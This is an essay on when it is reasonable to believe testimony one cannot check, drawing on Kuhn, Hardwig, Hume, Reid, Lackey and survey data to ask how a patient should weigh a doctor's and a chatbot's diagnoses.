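# Deferring to sources we cannot check, and what it means for trusting AI advisers

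## Believing what we cannot check ourselves

Most of what a person knows came from somebody else. Nearly everyone learns their date of birth, the distance to the Sun, how the liver works and who won the last election from other people, and hardly anyone checks these facts. Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any spoken or written statement by which a source tells someone that something is so. *Deference* is believing something because a source says it, without settling the matter oneself. The question of when deference is reasonable belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on the related question of how people use advice, and lately on how they use advice from AI systems.

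An ordinary case illustrates most of the difficulties. A patient has a red, warm, swollen calf. Her doctor looks at it, asks a few questions and tells her that she has cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection that a week of antibiotics should clear. A clot in a deep vein can look much the same, and it can travel to the lungs and kill. The patient cannot tell the two apart. She believes the doctor and goes home with the antibiotics. That evening she describes the leg to a chatbot and gets a second opinion, which may not match the first.

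### Testimony, authority and trust

Both verdicts count as testimony under the broad definition above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes stricter ones. C. A. J. Coady counted a statement as testimony only if it was evidence for what it stated, the speaker had the competence or credentials to make it, and it bore on an unresolved question. Critics replied that a man who announces that people spontaneously combust all the time, with no idea what he is talking about, has still testified, though he has given his hearers no evidence. Elizabeth Fricker therefore dropped the restrictions on subject and speaker. Jennifer Lackey distinguished what a speaker reasonably intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker to be conveying, and counted both as testimony.

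The broad definition is useful because it separates whether a source has testified from whether the source is any good, so a quack's diagnosis still counts as testimony. It also covers the chatbot without a long argument about whether a program can intend anything, since the patient takes the words on the screen as information about her leg and has to decide whether to believe them.

An *epistemic authority* is a source in a much better position than a given person to get the truth about some subject. An *expert* is someone who knows far more about the subject than most people do. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, makes the same distinction, treating authority as a relation between a source and a person, and expertise as a threshold that someone passes relative to a whole community. The doctor is an expert on swollen legs and an authority for this patient. If the patient were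 a vascular surgeon, the doctor would still be an expert but not an authority for her. A parent is an authority on thunder for a four-year-old without knowing much meteorology. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article uses a stricter definition, on which a source is an authority only if it is also an expert. The looser definition fits the patient's problem better, because she has to work out whether the source is better placed than she is, which is a separate question from how it ranks among doctors.

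*Trust* is an attitude towards a source, and *reliance* is the act of following its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers on people who take advice from AI systems and argues that ratings of trust are a poor guide to whether people use the advice well. Someone who thinks little of a system may still have to rely on it, just as a patient may have a low opinion of the only doctor in town but take the pills he prescribes. A patient may also trust the doctor completely and not take them. Deference differs from both because it is a belief. A patient who takes antibiotics as a low-risk precaution, with no view on whether her leg is infected, relies on the doctor without deferring to him.

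### Three ways of being unable to check

The patient may not have time to look into it herself. Much of medicine is open to anyone with a library card, and an intelligent adult could spend a month reading about swollen legs, but then she would have to do the same for her tax return, the brakes on her car and the water in her tap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as a standard objection to one demanding theory of testimony: most of us lack the time and resources to confirm the many facts we would need to find out at first hand whether what people say about history, medicine and biology is generally true.

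She may also lack the training to interpret the evidence, even when she has all of it. If she looked at an ultrasound image of her own vein, she would see grey smudges. Some years of medical school would teach her to read it, but she would have to defer a good deal more while she learned, since students of science, as the historian Thomas Kuhn observed, accept theories on the authority of their teachers and textbooks.

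Sometimes neither time nor training would help the patient, because she has no access to the evidence or the reasoning. The doctor judged partly by how her calf felt when pressed, and nobody can share that sensation with her. The obstacle is greater with an AI system, because no one has fully translated its computation into reasons. It produces its answer by arithmetic on a vast array of numbers, which a training process has adjusted over many examples. *Opacity* means that the person who receives a source's answer cannot follow how the source reached it.

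By that definition the doctor is opaque to the patient as well. According to Lange, the difference is that a doctor's colleagues share his framework and can reconstruct at least some of his reasoning even when he has not spelled it out, whereas many AI systems allow no such reconstruction. This description fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which will write out reasons on request. A doctor can examine those reasons like anybody else's, but it is still unclear whether they had much to do with how the chatbot reached its answer.

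The patient's useful options depend on why she cannot check the advice herself. If she lacks time, she can pay someone to check it for her. If she lacks training, a careful explanation may help her check some of it. If the advice comes from an opaque system, neither helps much, and people have to judge the system mainly by its results on past cases.

That last resort is a check on the *source* rather than the *claim*. Checking the claim means finding out whether the leg is infected. A scan could show a clot, and so could waiting until it got worse. Checking the source means finding out whether this adviser tends to be right about legs like hers. The patient can do little to check the claim, but she can look up the doctor's licence and ask whether he earns anything from the prescription. The chatbot has no licence, but she could look for published tests of how often it gets such cases right.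 Checking the source will not catch a good doctor's occasional mistake, and it will lead her to dismiss a quack even when he is right.

A second opinion falls somewhere between the two. If the chatbot also answers "cellulitis", that is some evidence about the leg, but its strength depends on how reliable the chatbot is, and the patient now has to check that too. It also depends on whether the chatbot reached its answer independently of the doctor. If the patient typed in the doctor's diagnosis along with her symptoms, the agreement may be very weak evidence.

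### Following right advice and wrong advice

Advisers make mistakes, so a person who takes advice can go wrong in two directions. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 80 of them right, and a user responds like this:

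| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Adviser is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The user rejected 4 of the 80 right answers, so her rate of underreliance is 5 per cent. She followed 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her rate of overreliance is 75 per cent. It is easy to divide the 15 by the 91 answers she followed instead, but the result, about 16 per cent, measures how often the advice she followed was wrong, not how often she caught wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis call this kind of scoring the traditional view of reliance and find it in 10 of their 22 papers. Newer measures also account for what the user thought before she saw the advice.

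This user has done about as well as her adviser, even though a rate of 75 per cent sounds bad. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, rejecting a wrong answer gives her the right one, so she gets 76 + 5 = 81 right, one more than the adviser. Diagnosis is usually harder, because a patient who correctly rejects "cellulitis" still has to find out what she does have. On questions with many possible answers, she beats the adviser only if she finds the right answer in all five cases where she rejected a wrong one, and she ties if she finds it in four.

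Now take a user who cannot tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones, and whose own judgement is right on 60 questions in 100. If she follows the adviser on half of the questions and goes her own way on the rest, she can expect 40 + 30 = 70 right answers. Never following gives her 60. Always following gives her 80. More generally, if she follows on a share *f* of the questions and her own judgement is right with probability *q*, she can expect

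100 × [0.8*f* + *q*(1 − *f*)]

right answers, and so long as *q* is below 0.8 the total rises with every increase in *f*. Her best policy is to follow every time. The score sheet will then show no underreliance at all and overreliance of 100 per cent, because she went along with every error the adviser made.

Raees and Papangelis grant that following an accurate system on everything can raise performance, but they deny that this is appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. That seems right about her skill, since she cannot catch errors and would keep accepting the adviser's answers if it got worse. But it is unfair as a criticism of her decision. She could not tell the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones, and a policy of rejecting more answers would have lost her more right ones than it spared her wrong ones. A high rate of overreliance therefore does not show, by itself,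 that anyone deferred unreasonably.

The argument needs both of its conditions, though. Suppose the patient got off a thirteen-hour flight two days before her leg swelled up, and forgot to tell the doctor. Long flights make clots more likely, so she has relevant evidence that he lacks. That gives her a reason to go back and ask again, even if she is no cleverer than he is. The percentages also count every error equally, although a missed clot does far more harm than a needless week of antibiotics.

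### How many people ask a chatbot

Like the patient, about half of US adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a report based on a survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. Only 8 per cent were using them for information about that autumn's elections. Of that group, 71 per cent used them to check whether things they had heard or read elsewhere were accurate.

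Records of conversations also support this. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports figures from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, for messages on its consumer plans. In September 2026, 28.1 per cent of them sought practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, and another 20.2 per cent were requests for information. Those categories include recipes and shopping questions, so they overstate how often the answer has serious consequences. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten, and its share rose to about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few doctors are available.

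Surveys show that people use chatbots for health questions both before and after seeing a doctor. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 25 per cent said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22 per cent to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that many people, especially younger adults, turn to AI for health information because care is expensive or hard to get. Among Pew's chatbot health users, 95 per cent called the information at least somewhat helpful. This is only a limited endorsement, because users can tell whether an answer was clear, quick and relevant, but usually not whether it was correct.

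The same survey also asked what people would accept at the doctor's office. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 3 per cent were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47 per cent were open to it if a human does a final review, and 41 per cent were not open to it at all. So a quarter of adults ask a chatbot what is wrong with them, typically with nobody reviewing the answer, yet almost none want a clinic to work that way. These findings are compatible because people can ask for a diagnosis without deferring to it, and they may be happy to hear one at home that they would not want anyone to act on without a second look. We cannot tell from the survey figures how many of them believe what they read.

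### Where the views divide

Nobody in this debate recommends checking everything or believing everyone, but philosophers disagree about whether trust should be the default. Reductionists hold that a patient needs her own reasons for thinking her doctor reliable before she believes him, while non-reductionists hold that she may believe him unless she has some reason for doubt. Philosophers also disagree about what she should do with her own reasons once the doctor has given his verdict. On the preemption view, the verdict replaces them, while on the total evidence view, she adds it to them and gives it a great deal of weight. Both disputes also apply to chatbots, along with a new one about whether a program can be an authority at all.

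Other disagreements depend at least partly on evidence about how people behave. A layperson has to tell a good source from a bad one without knowing the subject, and how well she can do this is an open question. Researchers have measured how closely people's trust matches a source's reliability and have tried various ways to improve the match, with mixed results. If the patient cannot check a source, somebody else may have to, and there is no agreement yet on who that should be.

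## Kuhn on learning science from authority

The doctor who examined the patient's swollen leg got most of his training by deferring to other people. Thomas Kuhn, who trained as a physicist before he turned to history, thought every scientist starts out this way. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that textbooks give people a false picture of how science develops. His remark that students accept theories on authority is only a few lines long and is part of his explanation of what textbook examples are for.

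### What textbook examples are for

A textbook chapter on Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) typically works through a block sliding down a slope, a swinging pendulum and a planet circling the Sun. The law gives the right answer each time, so a reader who wants to know why anyone believes it will naturally take these successes as the reason.

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* explains that the applications in textbooks are poor evidence for a theory, because textbook writers choose ones that the theory handles well. They leave out other ways to interpret the same results and the problems that scientists have failed to solve with the theory. A surgeon's list of patients who recovered would be poor evidence for the same reason if he kept no count of those who died. Students cannot fill the gaps themselves, because they know no rival theory and could not judge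 between the two if they did. "What alternatives have they, or what competence?" Kuhn asks. So they accept theories "on the authority of teacher and text, not because of evidence".

Science students do experiments, but a result that agrees with the textbook cannot do much to support the theory if everyone would blame the student for a result that disagreed. Suppose a student times a pendulum and calculates that falling objects accelerate at 8.9 metres per second squared, when the book gives 9.8. She will check her stopwatch, as she should. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who somehow gets the use of an observatory and finds a result that contradicts astronomy. He could rightly assume that he had made a mistake, as students do when they are learning to use the equipment.

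Kuhn denies that these omissions make textbooks propaganda. He grants that they would show extreme bias if textbook writers presented the applications as evidence, but he thinks they present them as training. By working through the pendulum, a student learns which forces to count, which to ignore and how to recognise the next problem of the same type. On this view, leaving out rival theories is no more biased than leaving Italian out of a French grammar.

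That defence clears the authors, but it helps the student less. Kuhn himself says that a reader can easily mistake the applications for evidence, and a reader who does will be more confident in the theory than the examples justify. Her belief may still be reasonable, but only if her teachers are in a position to know.

In a later chapter, Kuhn calls textbooks systematically misleading about the history of science. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle, in the seventeenth century, with defining a chemical element roughly as chemists do now. But Boyle said he was only paraphrasing a traditional idea, and he did so to argue that elements do not exist. A student who believes her chemistry textbook will therefore learn what an element is but be misled about Boyle's role, possibly by the same sentence.

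### Paradigms and normal science

Kuhn called what the textbooks teach a *paradigm*, meaning a scientific achievement that a whole community recognises and that gives it, for a time, model problems and solutions. Newton's mechanics is the standard example. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn admitted that he had also used the word for all the beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. *Normal science* is research that takes a paradigm for granted and tries to extend it, for instance by measuring a constant more precisely or applying the theory to a new case. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles. Someone doing a jigsaw assumes that the pieces fit together and does not trim them to fit.

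Taking the paradigm for granted saves scientists a lot of work. According to Kuhn, writers on optics before Newton all felt they had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they spent much of their writing arguing with other schools. Students of electricity worked in much the same way until the 1740s, when Benjamin Franklin produced a theory that explained nearly all the known effects. After that, they could stop arguing about fundamentals and do more precise and specialised experiments.

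Even students who defer to the best authorities of their day may learn theories that the scientific community later drops. Physics students, for example, learned in the eighteenth century that light consists of particles of matter, in the nineteenth that it is a wave, and in the twentieth that it consists of photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles.

Kuhn used stronger language in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", which he presented in 1961 and published in 1963. Schindler reports in *Normal Science* that Kuhn explicitly called scientific education dogmatic there and said that students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are joining. He used "dogma" mostly to mean a deep commitment to the paradigm and the expectation that its puzzles can be solved. This commitment is useful because a scientist who doubted that a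 puzzle had a solution would be unlikely to spend years looking for it.

### The moon's perigee

This kind of commitment could also keep people believing something false. Kuhn's best example of it working well concerns the Moon's orbit, which is slightly oval. The perigee, the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth, moves forward by about three degrees with every orbit and takes just under nine years to go all the way round. Newton's theory attributes this to the Sun's pull. But when Newton calculated how fast the perigee should move, he got only about half the observed speed.

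Kuhn says the discrepancy lasted for about sixty years while Europe's best mathematical physicists tried and failed to remove it. Occasionally someone proposed changing the inverse square law, under which the gravitational pull between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law could stand and that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. The calculation proceeds by successive approximations, and earlier attempts had stopped too soon. Kuhn says that nobody took the proposals to change the law very seriously, but this seems too strong, since Clairaut himself had made one in 1747.

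It was reasonable to keep trusting Newton because the false prediction did not come from his law alone. It came from the law together with a long and difficult calculation, and either could have been wrong. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an astronomer starts out 95 per cent sure of the law and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a mistake in the calculation. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an error in either is certain to produce a discrepancy. The chance of seeing one is then

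0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.24,

and once he has seen it, his confidence in the law should be

(0.95 × 0.20) / 0.24 ≈ 0.79.

He should be less sure than before, but he should still bet on Newton. If the calculation had been so simple that the chance of a mistake was only 1 per cent, the same discrepancy would have lowered his confidence to about 16 per cent. On these figures, he should probably lose patience eventually, because each decade in which good mathematicians searched for a mistake without finding one made a mistake less likely and the law more suspect.

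The perigee is a favourable case, and Kuhn mentions two others that ended differently. Newtonian theory gave the wrong speed for sound, and physicists unexpectedly found out why from experiments on heat done for another purpose. It also gave a slightly wrong motion for Mercury, an error that disappeared only when Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's. Nobody had seriously questioned Newton's theory because of either discrepancy. So trust in a theory can be justified despite a known failure, as it was with the Moon, but justified trust can still turn out to be misplaced. Even in the case of Mercury, astronomers had no better theory until Einstein supplied one, and Newton's still gave good answers about nearly everything else.

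### From students to working scientists

Kuhn's remark about students describes how people come to believe a theory, not what supports it, so it doesn't show that most scientific knowledge rests on authority. The measurements of the Moon existed whether or not a given student looked at them. And a student who goes on to do research will use the theory every day, which gives her some chance of noticing if it is wrong.

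Kuhn partly supported the larger claim. He wrote that both scientists and laypeople learn science from textbooks and the literature derived from them, to an extent unknown in other fields. A researcher can begin where the textbook stops and leave the foundations to textbook writers. This shows that scientists usually do not check what they were taught, but not that they would be unable to.

Hardwig supplied the missing argument, starting with laypeople. Suppose a doctor has evidence that a patient's leg is infected, and the patient has none. Hardwig holds that she can still have a good reason to believe it, namely a good reason to believe that the doctor has good reasons. She may know, for instance, that he has the right training and has examined her properly. Otherwise, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their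 society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew. Having more time would not always solve the problem. Hardwig doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity, given his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus".

He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. The patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading up on swollen legs. She can check on her doctor by asking other doctors, but then she is relying on them.

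Scientists are in much the same position with one another. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. No single person could have carried it out, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, explains that gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than any individual has, and that some projects need expertise from several specialities. Each author therefore depends on colleagues for most of the paper, roughly as the patient depends on her doctor, and unlike the student with the pendulum, will not outgrow that dependence.

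In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig concluded that trust is as basic to scientific knowledge as evidence is. He saw two ways to describe what the 99 authors know. Either the group knows the result and no member does, or each member knows it vicariously, without having the full justification. Both descriptions sound odd, but the alternative is to say that nobody knows the result.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig says in three papers that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. Hardwig means that an expert's word gives the hearer a reason to believe something without being evidence for it. This creates a difficulty, because he also says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and for the 99-author paper there is no such person. The simplest repair is to count a reliable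 colleague's word as evidence, as most philosophers do. Hardwig saw that his argument depended little on whether we call a patient's reasons for trusting a doctor evidence, since those reasons are worth nothing if the doctor has none.

### Popper's objection

Karl Popper, who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories, was appalled by Kuhn's normal scientist. In *Normal Science and its Dangers*, Popper (1970) called the normal scientist "a victim of indoctrination", someone who has learned a technique without asking why. He accepted that such people exist, and recalled his friend Philip Frank complaining, around 1933, about engineering students who only wanted to know the facts and were uneasy with any theory that was not generally accepted. But he denied that this attitude was normal among scientists, and thought that it would endanger science and even civilisation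 if it became normal. He thought universities should teach students to think critically.

Kuhn had already conceded much of this. He called scientific training narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps in orthodox theology. He said it prepares people badly for a crisis but defended it as very effective for solving puzzles. He also thought the community could tolerate rigid members, because a new idea usually comes from somebody young or new to the field, and within a generation the rest have accepted it or been replaced. That delay may be acceptable for science, but it is long for people who need advice in the meantime.

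His other, better defence is that repeated failure to make a theory work is informative when it comes from people trained to expect success. People who give up at the first discrepancy never find out whether the theory was wrong or they had made a mistake. The sixty years spent on the Moon's perigee were informative because the people working on it were competent and wanted Newton to be right.

More recently, Schindler has argued that Popper and many later writers misread Kuhn. On his reading, Kuhn's remarks on authority concern education, not research. Students accept theories uncritically because they cannot yet do otherwise, but once they mature they can judge for themselves whether the paradigm deserves their support. If they keep it, they do so because it has solved more problems than any available alternative. Schindler asks why dogmatic scientists would work so hard on the weaknesses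 of their own theories or ever switch to a new one. He adds that Kuhn avoided the word "dogmatism" for normal science in *Structure* and later refused to let anyone reprint the 1963 paper.

Schindler seems right about research, though some of the texts count against his reading. By his own account, Kuhn once applied "dogmatism" to normal science in the 1963 paper, and in 1970 he wrote of normal science as abandoning critical discourse. Education and research are also hard to separate. *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, by Patton, treats scientists' initiation into a tradition as a key part of Kuhn's explanation of why people working in different paradigms have trouble understanding each other. If training shapes what a scientist can later see as a problem, it still affects her work after she graduates. And Popper's complaint was about the teaching in the first place, so saying that only the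 teaching is uncritical does not answer him.

A better answer is that teaching on authority need not be indoctrination. Clairaut, too, must have learned Newton's theory from books and teachers, and what he learned enabled him to find the mistake. Whether most scientists keep that critical ability is a factual question. L. Pearce Williams, a historian writing in the same volume as Popper, complained that neither Popper nor Kuhn had the evidence to settle it. He pointed to Michael Faraday, whose published work on electricity in the 1830s looks like steady puzzle-solving, but whose diary and letters show that he was testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force from 1821 onwards.

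### When scientific authority deserves trust

Kuhn argues in his later chapters that when scientists disagree about the paradigm itself, only the specialists can settle the matter. One of the strongest unwritten rules of science forbids appeals to heads of state or to the general public. The specialists will be reluctant to accept a new paradigm unless it seems to solve some recognised problem that nothing else can solve, and promises to keep most of the problem-solving ability they already have. Kuhn says that a paradigm change decided by outside authority might still be a revolution, but not a scientific one.

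The winners of a scientific revolution train the next generation and write its textbooks, and Kuhn conceded that a comparison with the rewritten history in Orwell's *1984* was not altogether out of place. He also doubted that successive paradigms bring scientists closer to the truth, and claimed only that they solve more problems, more precisely. That may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether antibiotics will clear up her leg infection. But the fact that specialists judge their own work cannot be sufficient reason to trust them, because astrologers could equally say that only astrologers are competent to judge astrology.

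Kuhn's examples suggest what else is needed, though he did not list the conditions himself. Some specialists must be able to check the work and have a reason to do so, and there must be some way for failures to become known.

The first of these is the easiest to meet. Scientists write for colleagues with the same training, who can follow the argument and repeat the calculation. The 99-author paper shows why the ability to check is not enough. Suppose its result depends on 99 separate pieces of work, each with a 0.99 probability of being right, and any one mistake would spoil it. If the mistakes are independent, the result has a 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent, chance of being right. If colleagues check every piece and catch nine mistakes in ten, that chance rises to about 91 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they show how much a large collaboration depends on people actually checking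 one another's work.

A theory's rivals are the people most likely to look for its weakest point. Kuhn tells how Siméon Poisson, who at first opposed Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, worked out that it implied something absurd: a white spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disk. The spot was there, and opposition to the theory collapsed. This was much stronger evidence than another success picked by the theory's supporters, because an opponent had found it while looking for a weakness.

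Kuhn's account also implies that this sort of rivalry is usually scarce. During normal science there are few competing schools, and scientists compete to solve puzzles within the paradigm. They have good reason to check each other's measurements, but much less reason to check what they all learned from the same textbooks. A layperson therefore has better grounds to think that rivals have scrutinized a particular result than that they have scrutinized the framework behind it. Trust in the framework has to rest more on its record of success, which may be very long.

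The failure over the perigee came to light because Newton's theory gave a definite number that anyone with a good telescope could compare with the sky. A theory that predicted only that the perigee would move would have passed. News of a failure also has to reach the people who rely on the authority, and with Kuhn's own book it may not have. Matthews (2022), in *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, a hostile account, says that teachers and education researchers took up *Structure* with enthusiasm while many philosophers and historians were rejecting its main claims. Kuhn later withdrew or softened several of those claims, but few people in education noticed. If Matthews is right, the people who train science teachers accepted a theory of science on authority and never heard the results when specialists checked it.

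These conditions apply to any source, including AI advisers, and a layperson can seldom confirm for herself that they hold. The patient may have read that doctors review each other's work and that hospitals investigate their mistakes, but she will have learned that from someone else too.

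## Whether trust in a source has to be earned

The patient cannot confirm that doctors check one another's work, but she may not need to. Reductionists think she needs some evidence of her doctor's reliability before she believes him, and non-reductionists think she does not. These positions go back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid, respectively. Both accepted that testimony can be reasonable to believe, and they disagreed mainly about why.

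### Reasons before belief

Hume thought that we learn from other people's reports the same way we learn from smoke. Someone who has often seen smoke and fire together infers a fire from the smoke, and someone who has often found that reports match the facts infers the fact from the report. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), he held that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than relying on testimony. But because he thought it was reasoning, he thought the hearer had to supply the premises. A report is only a noise that somebody made, and people make such noises for many purposes. Without some experience connecting the noise with the truth, it is hard to see why it should count as evidence.

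Coady objected that nobody has time to check enough reports first-hand, and that using other people's reports to check them would be circular. Hume's defenders can reply that the patient needn't check everything. If three strangers separately direct her to the same street for the station, the simplest explanation is that the station is there. That reply seems to work for directions, but it doesn't easily extend to claims about bacterial infections.

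Elizabeth Fricker argued that testimony is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability, since most people are excellent sources on what music they like and much worse ones on politics. She therefore asked for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and required hearers to monitor each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Such reasons are much easier to find than reasons to trust testimony in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who says he has got a puppy. You can visit him to check, and after a few such checks you know how reliable he is.

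Reductionists have more difficulty explaining trust in a stranger. A traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by the way to her hotel, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe this, though she knows nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies for the reductionists that she does know something about the situation. Locals can usually find their city's hotels, and few of them gain anything by misdirecting tourists. The patient has similar reasons, because she is in a clinic and the man has a licence on the wall. But she only knows what a licence means because someone told her, and a strict reductionist wants reasons that do not rest on testimony.

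### Trust as the default

Reid thought that God had given human beings two complementary dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He compared testimony with perception. People believe their eyes until something goes wrong, without first proving them reliable, and any attempt at proof would have to use them. Reid saw no reason to hold testimony to a stricter standard.

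Coady added an argument from language. Children can learn what "dog" means only because the people around them mostly say it when there is a dog. If most statements were false, words would have no settled meanings and testimony would be impossible. Since we do understand one another, people must generally speak the truth. The argument is strongest for simple remarks about things in plain view. A community could agree on the meaning of "infection" and still be wrong about nearly every case of it, as Europe's doctors were for centuries.

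Tyler Burge (1993) gave the default its most general form, arguing that a hearer is entitled to "accept as true something that is presented as true" if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He compared language with memory. Someone halfway through a long calculation relies on her memory of the earlier steps without first establishing that it is good, and Burge thought that language carries content between people in much the same way.

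Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, denies that memory and testimony are alike. A detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum is the murderer and later reports this to the chief of police. If the detective still believes it, his reasons are still the clues, even if he isn't thinking of them. The chief has never seen the clues and knows only that the detective says it was Plum, so whether he should believe it depends on what he has reason to think of the detective. This seems right, and it removes much of the support for Burge's comparison. It does not refute default trust, because the chief might be entitled to assume that the detective is competent without having evidence for it, a possibility Barnett leaves open.

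### Small children and anonymous bloggers

Each side has a group of cases that is hard for it to explain. For reductionists, the hard cases are small children. A three-year-old learns from her parents that the stove is hot and that her grandmother lives in Leeds, and these beliefs seem justified. But she has not lived long enough to collect evidence that her parents are reliable, and she would need to learn a great deal from them before she could.

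Fricker's answer was to exempt children, who may simply believe what they are told while they are developing, and to demand reasons only from adults. That gives the right result for the three-year-old, but an adult judges a speaker against what she already knows about people, professions and the world, and she learned much of this while she was exempt. If the exemption is legitimate, then adult caution rests partly on default trust.

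Non-reductionists face the objection that their view permits gullibility. In Fricker's example, a reader finds a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. She has no reason to doubt the post but also no reason to believe it, and believing it would be foolish. In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no idea whether aliens tell the truth or use these words as we do. Nothing counts against the report, yet it would be irrational to believe it.

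Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that a hearer must also watch for reasons to doubt. This handles the case of the blogger, since an alert reader knows how unreliable the internet can be. It helps less with the aliens, because being alert is no use to someone who has no idea what to look for. The requirement also brings non-reductionism closer to reductionism. A hearer who watches for reasons to doubt and finds none has some evidence that there are none, which is close to what Fricker wanted.

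### Lackey's middle view

Lackey concluded that the hearer needs reasons for trusting the speaker that do not come from testimony, and that the speaker must also actually be reliable. Because the speaker's reliability is required too, the hearer's reasons can be weak, just strong enough that believing the speaker is not irrational.

This gives plausible answers in most of the cases. The traveller's general knowledge of passers-by meets her half of the requirement, and the passer-by meets the other half if he knows the area. The notebook fails because its reader has no evidence about its reliability. Lackey thinks that even small children can meet the weaker demand, though critics doubt it. If the demand is weak enough for a three-year-old to meet, it may not rule out many bloggers as sources.

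Her view also means that a hearer's efforts do not settle whether the hearer's belief is justified. A patient with a good doctor is justified in believing that she has cellulitis, but she would not be if the doctor were an impostor with an excellent manner and a forged licence, even if she behaved in exactly the same way.

### Two sources the hearer cannot tell apart

Other philosophers put even more weight on how reliable the source really is. *Testimonial reliabilism* is the view that a belief based on testimony is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Reliabilists disagree about whether the process that counts is the speaker's in arriving at the statement or the hearer's in deciding whether to accept it.

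Goldberg argues that whether a listener gains knowledge from what she is told depends partly on the speaker. In one example, Wilma has known Fred for years to be truthful, and he tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he has made it up, which he has never done before, but Barney happens to have been there. Wilma listens with the same care and forms the same true belief in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first.

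Barnett raises a problem for reliabilists who think that whether you are justified in believing a speaker depends on the speaker's reliability. In his example, Sherlock and Clouseau tell you about unrelated matters, and you believe both. Sherlock is reliable and Clouseau is not, but your evidence does not favour either of them. These reliabilists have to say that you are justified in believing Sherlock and unjustified in believing Clouseau. If you are not justified in believing Clouseau, you ought to suspend judgement about what he told you. But it would be flagrantly irrational to believe Sherlock and suspend judgement on Clouseau with no reason to rate one above the other. Barnett concludes that the two beliefs are equally justified or equally unjustified.

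A reliabilist might reply that you used the same method both times, trusting what people say, so either both beliefs are justified or neither is. Barnett suspects that the problem will return in some other case, however we divide up methods. A bolder reply is to deny that justification has anything to do with what it would be rational for you to believe. Few reliabilists want to say this, since most already hold that you are not justified in believing a reliable source if you have strong reason to think it unreliable.

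Lackey faces the same difficulty because she also requires a reliable speaker, though she can at least say that you did your part equally well both times. It seems best to separate the question of whether a hearer gains knowledge from the question of what she should believe. Barnett grants that a source's quality affects the first, and reliabilism is convincing about that. But the patient with two opinions about her leg wants to know what to believe tonight, and she cannot follow the advice to believe the reliable one because she cannot tell which one that is.

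### How children choose whom to believe

Much of this argument relies on assumptions about what hearers can do, and psychologists have tested some of these assumptions, mostly on children. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes a 2004 experiment by Melissa Koenig and colleagues in which children watched two speakers name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The speakers then gave different names, "mido" and "toma", to an object the children had never seen. When the experimenters asked what it was called, the children consistently chose the accurate speaker's word.

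Preschoolers tend to trust a confident speaker over a hesitant one, but the speakers' past accuracy can reverse that preference. In the experiments in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, children answered four questions on which a confident and a hesitant speaker disagreed. With nothing else to go on, they sided with the confident speaker on an average of 2.35 questions, where guessing would give 2. Children who had first heard the confident speaker say false things about familiar animals, while the hesitant one got them right, sided with the confident speaker on only 1.62. Both differences from chance are small.

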